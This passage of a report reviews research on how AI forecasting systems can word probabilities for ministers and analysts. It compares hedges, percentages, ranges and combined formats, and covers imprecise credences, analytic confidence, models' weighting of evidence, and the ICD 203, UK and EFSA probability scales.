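| A confidently worded answer is wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both (the two multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The combined risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The model's error rate was 32% higher in Japanese and readers' reliance was 19% higher, so the model contributed more to the difference. This estimate is rough because it multiplies reliance measured on geography questions by an error rate measured on exam questions. It also assumes that people are no better than chance at noticing which confident answers are wrong.

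GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, probably because hedges are so common in ordinary Japanese that readers take them less as a warning. A foreign ministry that has an AI system translate a hedge literally may therefore change how much its readers rely on the claim. A percentage avoids this problem, although the study didn't show participants any percentages.

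### Percentages beside the answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used medical questions much like those in the hedging experiment, but showed numerical scores instead of hedges. The 192 participants saw no information about uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words with a score for each. The single score made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the system more. People who saw a score for each step did less outside checking, perhaps because they felt the system had already shown them where the problems were. Shading individual words made people agree with the system more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

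Hedges prompted people to check answers, while detailed scores discouraged checking. The two studies used different models and displays, so they don't cleanly compare words with numbers. Still, the findings are a reason not to put a separate percentage on every sentence of a brief.

Some results for percentages are better. In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 18 people who saw the AI system's confidence level became significantly more accurate, although their trust did not change. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and each person answered every question three times.

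Whether percentages help also depends on how accurate they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team first gave its own answer and then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence percentage and an explanation. On one question, one system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. When the people and the AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence did little better than guessing.

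Across the tournaments, players were more likely to fail to adopt a correct AI answer (3.9% of opportunities) than to drop their own correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%). They did worst when one of the AI systems repeated the team's own mistake, failing to adopt the correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. A minister who already believes that a ceasefire will hold may be just as hard to persuade otherwise if one of two chatbots agrees with her.

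Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Teams also improved with practice, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Officials who use the same system every week may improve too, if they find out how its answers turned out.

People may be better than AI systems at putting their confidence into words. *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, a study of human judgments, found that phrases like "very likely" separated people's right choices from their wrong ones more reliably than percentages did. The AI models in Kumaran's study did about equally badly in both formats. Arguments for using words that are based on human experts may therefore not apply to AI systems.

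### Whether better calibration changes decisions

Better-calibrated forecasts may not change what officials do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people playing loan officers rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, saw a system's probability that the borrower would repay, and could then change their rating. Participants learned the outcome after each case.

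Some groups saw raw figures from a neural network, which differed from the observed frequencies by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans. Other groups saw recalibrated figures, which were off by less than 1 point. Recalibration barely changed people's trust or how closely their decisions tracked the figures.

This is not surprising, because 20 outcomes are far too few to reveal an average error of 9 points. But when the researchers made the forecasts useless by pairing them with random outcomes, people trusted the forecaster least and followed its figures less closely in their decisions.

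Calibration still matters despite this result. If people act on a figure in the same way whether or not it is calibrated, its errors will affect their decisions. A minister who sees 30% when the calibrated figure is 39% leaves the depot where it is, and she cannot tell from her own reaction that the figure is too low.

Nizri and colleagues also tested a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p* is:

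*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers set γ to 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans. The formula then implies that people treat 90% as about 79%, and 5% as about 11%. The researchers therefore ran the formula approximately in reverse and displayed a more extreme figure than the system's own, such as roughly 90% instead of 80%. In both tasks, decisions tracked the adjusted figures significantly more closely than the calibrated ones.

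Stretching probabilities towards 0 and 100% would be a mistake in a government brief. A system that gave a coup an 11% chance would display about 5%. If the minister's threshold for strengthening embassy security were 8%, and she or her staff compared the displayed figure with it, she would wrongly do nothing. The experiment measured how closely decisions tracked the figures, not whether the decisions were better. Stretching the figures may simply have made them easier to match to a five-point scale.

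Telling readers about the system's record is a more honest way to influence how much they rely on it. Nizri and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's confidence in each prediction had little effect on people's trust, while its stated overall accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves had a larger effect.

### The missing experiment with officials

Most of the people in these studies were lay users answering factual questions. Warren and colleagues compared words with percentages but measured impressions, not decisions. Kim and colleagues measured decisions but tested only words. The doctors who worked with a simulated AI system saw only percentages. None of these studies gave one group an AI forecast in words and another group the same forecast in percentages, then counted the good and bad decisions in each group.

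In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system advised people on whether the person in an image was "more likely" to be over or under 21. The results suggest that people may react to such advice according to whether it confirms what they already think, rather than combining it with their own view as a statistician would. The paper's suggestions for later experiments include replacing "more likely" with a calibrated probability, and first asking people what they think the phrase means mathematically.

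No published experiment appears to have given ministers, legislators or intelligence analysts AI forecasts in different formats. The closest is Liu and Sinchaisri's city management game, in which participants only played the role of officials. The War College experiment tested real officials with words and percentages, but the advice did not come from an AI system.

Officials could rely on AI advice more or less than the lay users did. They know more about the subject and have staff who can check a claim, which should help them reject bad advice. But they have less time, and in the pathology experiment people relied more on AI figures under time pressure.

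Governments could run the missing experiment, since many of their officials already use AI. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 report that 37% of UK government departments were actively using AI, and notes that an AI tool called Redbox had helped streamline ministers' paperwork. A ministry could show officials old forecasts from its AI system about events that few of them would remember. Half would read "unlikely" and half "30%", and all of them would know what it costs to act and what they would lose by not acting. The better format is the one that leads officials to decisions with lower total costs.

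The experiment should also record whether officials use the forecast at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a 20% chance of an event doesn't tell them whether a particular action would change it. Moving the depot doesn't affect the ceasefire, so a single probability is enough for that decision. If the minister is choosing whether to send a mediator, she needs two probabilities, one if she sends the mediator and one if she doesn't. An experiment that only compared "unlikely" with "30%" would overlook the missing second probability, which matters more than the wording.

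## Ranges, and words combined with numbers

An experiment that compares only "unlikely" with "30%" would also leave out several formats that a ministry could choose for its AI system, such as "unlikely (30%)", "20 to 40%", or a single figure with a separate sentence describing the evidence.

### Putting the figure beside the word

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared a word, a range and the two together. Their 1,202 participants, all from Canada or the United States, first saw NATO's standard scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90% and "unlikely" 10 to 40%. They then read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. In one version it was "likely" that half of them would survive, in another there was a "60% - 90% chance" of this, and a third gave both. Other participants read the equivalent versions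 for "unlikely", or read that half would die. Everyone then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind, along with the lowest and highest figures he could have meant. These are the results for people who had seen the full scale:

| | Word alone | Word and range | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate fell inside the NATO range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average share of the reader's own range inside the NATO range | 40% | 72% | 75% |
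| Best estimate fell within 1 point of 50% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

Adding the word to the range did not help. Among people who read only the word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, even though they had just read the scale. About 11% of them gave 50% as their estimate and as both the lowest and highest figures. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people could not turn a probability word into a number at all, although they were no less numerate than the rest. The forecast's wording may have contributed, because it mentioned "half" of the civilians, and people who read only the word saw no other proportion in it.

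The result for numbers is less impressive than it looks, because the forecast stayed on the screen and people who had the range only needed to pick a figure from it. Even so, three in ten put their best estimate outside it. The numbers in the scale itself made little difference. Among people who read only the word, the best estimates of those who had seen a scale without numbers agreed with NATO's ranges about as often as the estimates of those who had seen the full scale.

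In a 2019 experiment reported in *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested where to put the figures that explain probability terms. They showed 924 volunteers, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from real US intelligence reports. The sentences used terms from the US scale, ICD 203, and the researchers varied how readers could find out what the terms meant.

| Where the official figures appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
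|---|---|---|
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |
| In a box that opened when the reader hovered over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |

The researchers calculated overlap as the number of percentage points that the reader's range and the official range share, divided by the number the two cover together. For example, if a reader answers 1 to 15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. A reader who gives a narrow range inside the official one gets a lower score under this method, so 66% understates how well readers did.

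Only about half of the people given the link or the hover box used it, and those who opened the table did so for about two sentences in eight. Even among people who used these aids, overlap was only 44% with the table and 49% with the box. This is decent evidence that AI briefing tools should put the figure in the sentence, though developers may like hover boxes because they keep the page tidy.

Professionals don't reliably follow the scales either. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, found that 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets did not fully follow official scales when interpreting English probability words. The researchers also tried showing the probability as the thickness or darkness of a line. Neither did better than words, and thickness did worse.

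Both experiments that included figures in the sentence used the official range for the word, not the analyst's own estimate. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers can mistake such a range for the uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose an AI system estimates a 38% chance that the ceasefire will collapse and writes "unlikely (20 to 45%)". The range only defines "unlikely", but the minister may think the system couldn't narrow its estimate any further. Since the system has a figure, it would inform her better by writing "a 38% chance (unlikely)".

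### What the word can add and what it can spoil

There are still reasons to keep the word. Some agencies' rules require one, and it gives a reader who skims the page some idea of the probability. It also helps readers catch copying errors. If an AI system that shortens a brief turns 70% into 30%, readers can see that "likely (30%)" is wrong, while "30%" by itself looks fine.

A combined format may also help analysts who prefer words, Kent's "poets", get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe how Barnes promoted expressions such as "very unlikely (1/10)" in his Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011. Barnes reported that his analysts resisted at first but became accustomed to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them.

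However, adding a word can make readers misjudge the figure. Mandel and Irwin cite a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Those who saw "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk far more than those who saw only the figure. The official European meaning of "common" is far from the ordinary one. Terms in the middle of the US scale should mislead readers less, because their official meanings are closer to ordinary usage.

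Even a word that matches its number can damage the forecaster's reputation. In the first of three experiments in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would travel at least 3.5 km. The forecast was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, then rated him again after learning that the lava had gone that far.

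His credibility fell in every group, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" lowered it significantly more than "20% likelihood" did. Participants also judged the forecast with the number first more correct than the word alone. Jenkins and colleagues attribute this to the directionality of "unlikely", which makes the forecast look wrong when the event happens. They recount related experiments in which people saw past results and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the lava will extend … km". Many chose a distance greater than any shown, as if "unlikely" meant "never". Adding a percentage after the word did not remove this effect, but putting the percentage first nearly removed it.

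An AI system that has to use both words and numbers should therefore put the number first. The order matters less for positive words, since earlier work by the same researchers found no difference between formats when a "likely" event failed to happen. In the lava experiment, the format affected people's opinions of the forecaster but not whether they would evacuate the city.

### How readers treat a range

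A range can show that a forecast is rough without a vague word. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people mock intelligence forecasts with a written account of the evidence and either a single number or a range. Readers responded to the extra uncertainty in the range. The written account also seemed to influence their judgments less when a range accompanied it.

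That second effect could be useful, because a good story can influence readers more than a number does. Dieckmann's earlier dissertation on forecasts of terrorist attacks, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), found that the story affected readers' sense of the risk more than the stated probability did, and that less numerate readers relied on the story most. AI systems write fluent accounts of almost any evidence, so anything that reduces the influence of the prose is worth testing with AI briefs.

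After the event, people tended to blame the forecaster less, and find the source more credible, if the forecast had been a range. But in experiments on floods and forest fires, Jenkins and colleagues found that forecasts of "10 – 30% likelihood" and "20% likelihood" lost about the same amount of credibility, as did a narrower range of 15 to 25%. The protection that ranges give forecasters may therefore depend on the subject or on how the researchers asked about blame. If the protection is real, it creates a bad incentive, because a department could avoid blame by widening every range, even to "10 to 90%", which would be useless to a minister.

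Many officials worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using news reports about figures such as unemployment. According to the University of Cambridge, their experiments, including one on the BBC News website, found that numerical ranges helped people grasp the uncertainty while maintaining trust in the data and its source. Trust fell more when the uncertainty was expressed in words, as in a warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. This supports giving ranges for quantities, such as the number of refugees who will cross a border. A range for a probability is harder to understand, because it describes uncertainty about a figure that already expresses uncertainty.

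Readers also disagree about which values within a range are most probable. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that some people see the middle as most probable and others don't, similarly for ranges of probabilities and of outcomes. More numerate people were more likely to favour the middle. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate people were more likely to treat all values in an interval as about equally probable, so the role of numeracy is unclear. Adding a best estimate made more readers favour the middle.

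The disagreement doesn't change the decision about the relief depot. The minister's range for a collapse is 20 to 40%, and moving the depot is worthwhile above 35%. Whether she spreads her belief evenly over the range or concentrates it in the middle, it averages 30%, so she leaves the depot where it is. The range becomes a problem if she picks whichever end suits her. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See* that people's motives affect how they read an ambiguous range. A minister who already wants the depot moved can say that the risk is "as high as 40%", and her finance colleague can answer that it may be only 20%. Giving a best estimate of 30% makes it harder for either of them to rely on the end they prefer.

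### Whether a credence can be a range

Philosophers disagree about whether a range can be a person's actual credence or only a rough description of one. James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), argues that thin evidence calls for a set of probabilities. Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), argues that rational credences are always single numbers.

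Suppose someone hands you a coin that may be biased in either direction and to any degree. If you spread your belief evenly over every possible bias, you get a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. You also get an 11% chance that 100 tosses will produce at least 90 heads, because every total from 0 to 100 becomes equally probable. Nothing you know about the coin supports that 11%. Joyce objects that any single distribution commits you to definite opinions that your evidence doesn't support. He thinks your credence should instead be the whole set of probabilities that your evidence doesn't rule out.

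Elga's reply is about what such a person may do. Imagine that the minister is offered two contracts, one after the other, and knows that both are coming:

- The first pays her government £15 million if the ceasefire holds and costs it £10 million if the ceasefire collapses.
- The second pays £15 million if the ceasefire collapses and costs £10 million if it holds.

Taking both contracts guarantees £5 million, so refusing both is a mistake. If the chance of a collapse is *p*, the first contract is worth 15 − 25*p* on average, in millions of pounds, and the second 25*p* − 10. The first is worth taking when *p* is below 60%, and the second when *p* is above 40%, so anyone with a single credence will want at least one of them. But suppose the minister's credence is a range, 20 to 80%. Each contract is worth taking at one end of the range but not at the other, and the most natural rules for imprecise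 credences let her refuse each one when it is offered. Elga argues that no plausible rule can forbid her from refusing both while leaving her credence imprecise.

She could avoid the mistake by judging the two contracts as one plan. Elga objects that this makes her choice about the second contract depend on what she did about the first, even though the first no longer affects what she stands to gain from the second. The objection seems weaker for governments than for individuals, because a ministry can adopt a policy in advance and hold its officials to it. But the simplest such policy would be to act on the middle of every range, which amounts to using a single credence.

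For an AI brief on the ceasefire, Joyce's view supports writing "20 to 40%" when the evidence is thin. The range contains the minister's threshold for moving the depot, so the evidence isn't enough to decide the question, and she has to rely on other grounds, such as how cautious she wants to be. Elga's view supports writing "30%" and describing the thin evidence separately, because the minister has to act on some figure. The second brief is easier to use and to score, but if the description is dropped before the brief reaches her, she loses the important information that the evidence is thin.

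### Two kinds of 50%

A 50% credence can rest on excellent evidence or on none. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* that this difference matters a great deal if a minister can wait, but not if she has to decide today, because in standard decision theory only the probability counts for an immediate decision.

Suppose the ceasefire has a 50% chance of collapsing. Moving the depot costs £3.5 million and losing it would cost £10 million, so the minister should move it if she has to decide now. If the 50% comes from months of good reporting, another week will probably leave it at 50%, and she gains nothing by waiting. If it comes from ignorance, a week of inquiries might move it to 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. At 10% she would leave the depot and expect to lose £1 million, and at 90% she would move it for £3.5 million. Her average cost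 is then £2.25 million, which is £1.25 million less than moving the depot now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if her expected loss from a collapse during that week is less than £1.25 million.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the usual labels of low, moderate and high confidence hide three separate things: how reliable the available evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Two decisions by American presidents show why the third needs its own sentence.

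In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he could not find the programme's other parts and so gave the judgment "with low confidence". Bush decided not to strike the reactor, which was years away from producing material for a weapon and which the agencies could keep watching.

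In 2010 officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates later ranged from 60 to 95%. Obama first asked for more intelligence, and by spring 2011 the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it. Meanwhile the people in the compound might leave or notice that someone was watching them. Obama ordered the raid although the evidence was weaker and the disagreement greater than in the Syrian case. (Bush also had other reasons for holding back, including a policy that required an imminent threat.)

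Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three invented decisions, including a hostage rescue with a 60 or 75% chance that the hostages were at the site. Each scenario also described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and the estimate as likely or unlikely to change with more study. All three descriptions affected the officials' answers. These are their average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of whether to gather more information first:

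| | Estimate could change | Estimate would not change much |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Officials were keen to wait when waiting could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. When waiting couldn't change it, they were still reluctant to act if the analysts disagreed. They followed this sensible pattern without training. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made forecasts and rated them on the same three points. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways, so even beginners can tell the three apart.

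US analysts already have to put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. An AI brief could go further and replace "moderate confidence" with a statement of what new information is due, when it will arrive and how much it could change the estimate.

### Whether language models keep track of their evidence

To write such a statement honestly, an AI system must correctly assess how much evidence supports its figure. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026) with coin tosses, where the right answer is known exactly.

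If you start with no idea of a coin's bias and see *k* heads in *n* tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do 20 heads in 40. One more head moves the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues call the current estimate the content of a belief. They define the belief's weight as the number of new observations that should count as much as it does. They measured weight by giving a model new tosses and comparing how much the old and new evidence each affected its answer. A model that has seen 64 tosses should give its belief as much weight as 64 new ones.

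The nine open models they tested, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, did not do this. The researchers gave each model 64 tosses, either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the totals. The two forms should count equally. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the models gave the full record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64. The largest models came no closer to the right weight than the smallest.

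Li and colleagues also picked cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after the record as after the summary, and then added the same 16 tosses to both. The two estimates diverged in five of the six models in this test. Four models revised their estimates about twice as much after the summary as after the record, while a fifth revised its estimate 2.5 times as much after the record. Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight again each time from the text they are given.

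Reasoning largely fixed the problem. When three of the models wrote out the totals before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the summary or the record. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

This matters for any system that updates a forecast every week from its own notes. If the notes contain only "30% chance of collapse", they don't show whether one new rumour should move the figure by 2 points or 20. The notes should list the evidence, and the system should review that list before revising the figure. Stating the amount of evidence isn't enough, since several models misread even a plain count.

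Evidence about a ceasefire is much harder to weigh than coin tosses, because ten newspaper articles may all repeat one source. Li and colleagues measured how models revise their estimates, not whether they can describe their evidence in words, so a model that updates well might still write "high confidence" without good reason. A ministry can check this by asking the system how far a new report would move its forecast, then giving the report to a fresh copy and comparing the actual change with the predicted one.

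### One brief in five formats

Suppose it is early December, and an AI system is briefing an energy minister on whether a neighbouring country will halt its gas exports before the end of January. Reserving emergency gas would cost £24 million and would prevent a loss of £80 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 30%. The system's credence is 35%. It could write any of the following:

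1. A halt to gas exports before the end of January is unlikely.
2. There is a 35% chance of a halt to gas exports before the end of January.
3. There is a 35% chance (unlikely) of a halt to gas exports before the end of January.
4. There is a 20 to 50% chance of a halt to gas exports before the end of January.
5. There is a 35% chance of a halt to gas exports before the end of January. The evidence is thin and consists mostly of press reports. The pipeline operator will publish its winter schedule on 12 December, which could move this estimate to about 20% or about 50%.

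| Format | What the minister can decide | What her office can check later | What she could misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Word | Very little, because "unlikely" covers 20 to 45% on the US scale | Nothing, until someone gives the word a number | She may take it to mean about 15%, or as advice not to buy |
| 2. Point number | To reserve the gas now | The Brier score, and calibration over many forecasts | She may think the evidence is good |
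| 3. Combined format | To reserve the gas now | The same, and whether the word fits the figure | She may remember "unlikely" and forget the 35% |
| 4. Range | Nothing definite, because the range includes 30% | Nothing exact, until someone picks a figure from the range | She may choose the end she prefers, or take the range for the definition of a word |
| 5. Point number with evidence | Whether to reserve the gas now or wait until 12 December | The score, and whether the schedule moved the estimate as expected | She may lower the 35% because the evidence is thin |

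The fifth version can change her decision. Reserving the gas now costs £24 million. If she waits and the estimate falls to 20%, she can go without the gas and expect to lose £16 million. If it rises to 50%, she can still reserve the gas. The two results are equally probable, since they average 35%, so waiting costs her £20 million on average if the price stays the same. Waiting is better as long as the price on 12 December is below £32 million. With the second or third version, she would have reserved the gas at once and spent £4 million more on average than by waiting.

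The misreading in the last row is easy to make. Thin evidence is a reason to expect the 35% to change, but it could go up as easily as down, and the system has already accounted for the weakness of the press reports. The fifth version is also the longest, so if another AI system has to cut the brief to one line, it will probably keep the 35% and drop the date.

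## Rules that prescribe a format

An AI system writing the gas brief could use any of the five formats. An American intelligence analyst would have less choice, because ICD 203 requires a term from its scale whenever a report expresses a likelihood. For a likelihood of 35%, the analyst would have to write "unlikely" or "improbable".

### How ICD 203 works

The directive doesn't mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product that a US intelligence agency issues, so a product still has to meet the directive's standards when an AI system writes the draft.

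ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the scale's two rows of terms, and a report that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same assessment of probability. Otherwise a reader who sees "likely" on the first page and "probable" on the third may look for a difference the writer didn't intend. An AI system could easily mix the rows when merging several drafts, but this would be easy to detect with software.

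The percentages in the directive define its terms, and it has no rule on whether analysts may also print a figure. On a strict reading, "a 35% chance" breaks the rule unless the analyst adds the term, as in "a 35% chance (unlikely)". The scale runs only from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for a 0.5% monthly risk of a coup.

Besides choosing the right term, analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty, how far the judgment depends on assumptions, and whether it has changed since the last report. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the level of uncertainty. The fifth version of the gas brief, which cites thin press reports and a December date, comes close to meeting these requirements. The word "unlikely" on its own falls well short, even though it is an approved term.

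A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, released by ODNI in 2024, traces the longer history of the rule against putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty or confidence. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required analysts to state and explain their confidence but didn't define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low. All of them judged confidence mainly by the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception.

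Senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what these statements meant. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, had likelihood and confidence separated in the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's reports, and in 2015 ICD 203 extended the rule to all the agencies. But the confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Most reports appeared to default to "moderate" confidence, so a minister would learn very little from the label, even when it was in a separate sentence.

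The paper also gives an example of a pairing that makes no sense: Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, stated with low confidence. If low confidence means that new information could easily change the estimate, arithmetic shows why. Suppose an analyst's credence is 97%. Her possible estimates after the new information must also average 97%, so there is at most a 6% chance that it will lower her estimate to 50%. (With a higher chance, her estimates in the remaining cases would have to average more than 100%.) New information could much more easily move an estimate of 50% a long way. An AI system that attaches "low confidence" to "almost certain" has therefore probably got one of them wrong.

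In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with giving a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It ended the trial, but some of its later reports still gave judgments as percentages or as chances out of ten.

### Training and compliance

The 2015 text of ICD 203 only required agency heads to make sure their training programmes addressed the standards. A later amendment requires annual training for analysts. Each agency must also review its own products against the standards, and ODNI runs reviews across all agencies and reports the findings to Congress.

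These reviews can establish whether a report used the right terms and explained its uncertainty, but they don't have to establish whether the terms were accurate. Although the directive notes that clear judgments can be assessed for accuracy once the necessary information is available, it doesn't require anyone to record each likelihood and compare it with the outcome. An agency could therefore follow every rule on wording without learning how often the events it called "likely" happened.

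An AI system doesn't need annual training, since its instructions can include the scale and a second program can check the draft. That program can find terms from outside the scale, terms mixed from different rows, or a confidence level in the wrong sentence. It can check whether "likely" matches the system's credence only if the system has recorded a number.

### The case for four bands

A former analyst argues in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, published in The Cipher Brief, that the ICD 203 scale has failed in practice. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a "tiny percentage" used it. The analyst considers seven categories too many to weigh up, especially when answering a customer by email or phone, and has sat through debates over "likely" and "very likely" that the customer didn't need settled. The article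 proposes four categories instead, including "possible" for 30 to 50%.

The figure on usage is one person's recollection, and it is hard to interpret. The author says analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely". Both words are on the official scale, so many reports may have complied without their writers ever looking at the scale. But those writers may not have intended the probability ranges that the scale assigns to the words, which would be a more serious problem than the number of categories.

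The article also criticizes the scale for requiring precision to within five percentage points. The scale's boundaries do fall on multiples of five, but "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide. Skilled forecasters can draw much finer distinctions than that. In the study of rounded tournament forecasts, rounding to the seven ICD 203 bands reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average and rounding to three bands reduced it by about 12%, but the study didn't test four bands.

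Forecasts of rare events would lose the most accuracy. The author seems to use "unlikely" for anything below 30%, so the same word would describe a 1% chance of a coup and a 29% chance. If a reader takes the middle of that band, 15%, the expected Brier score for the 1% forecast rises from about 0.010 to 0.030, three times as bad. Under ICD 203, the middle of the band would be 3%, and the score would barely change.

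"Possible" is also a poor choice for one of the four terms, because people and AI models disagree about it more than about almost any other word. But calling a 40% chance of war "possible" rather than "unlikely", the official term, has the advantage of drawing attention to the war.

Still, analysts may do better with a crude scale they use than with a good one they ignore, and nobody seems to have tested whether four bands would raise compliance. This argument doesn't apply to an AI system, which can look up seven bands as easily as four. The author recommends comparing the analyst's estimate with an AI model's, and tried this by asking ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". As the article describes it, the question had no deadline, so nobody could score the answer on any scale.

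### Britain's yardstick and Europe's food safety guidance

British intelligence assessors use a "probability yardstick" that also has seven bands. The version that the Ministry of Defence published in 2023 has gaps between the bands. For example, "unlikely" covers about 25 to 35%, and the next term, "realistic possibility", starts at about 40%. The gaps reduce arguments over boundaries, but the six gaps are each 5 points wide, so 30% of the range from 0 to 100% has no term.

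The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks from food for the EU, leans towards numbers. Its 2018 guidance on uncertainty tells scientists to express their overall uncertainty in figures as far as the science allows. They may use probability words from a scale adapted from the climate panel's, but the figures are what count. Here is how the three scales would describe the same probabilities:

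| Probability | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | no term | remote chance | almost impossible |
| 3% | almost no chance | remote chance | extremely unlikely |
| 15% | very unlikely | highly unlikely | unlikely |
| 38% | unlikely | no term | about as likely as not |
| 42% | unlikely | realistic possibility | about as likely as not |
| 60% | likely | likely | about as likely as not |
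| 85% | very likely | highly likely | likely |
| 97% | almost certain | almost certain | extremely likely |

If a forecast puts the chance of war at 42%, an American reader is told that war is "unlikely" and a British reader that it is a "realistic possibility". The British term is the better warning, because "unlikely" could lead a minister to dismiss the risk. An AI system that briefs allied governments from one forecast should store the figure and look up each country's term for it, because reusing "unlikely" would give the British reader the wrong probability range.

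Under EFSA's guidance, scientists who can't give a probability should say so and avoid words such as "likely" that would imply one. They should also be wary of words like "negligible", because the officials who manage a risk should decide whether it is small enough to accept. The same concern about hidden advice arises when an AI system chooses between "some possibility" and "unlikely".

Estimating probabilities is easier in some ways in food safety than in foreign policy. EFSA's scientists often have laboratory data, and they can spend months on an opinion and use formal methods to get probabilities from experts. An intelligence analyst may have only an afternoon. An AI forecasting system falls between the two, since it can run a long, repeatable procedure on every question in minutes but usually has no laboratory data for foreign policy questions, such as whether a ceasefire will hold.

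### What US rules require of AI systems

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) limits which large language models federal agencies may buy. Under its "truth-seeking" principle, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order doesn't specify how, and it tells the officials who write the detailed guidance to avoid over-prescription and leave vendors some latitude.

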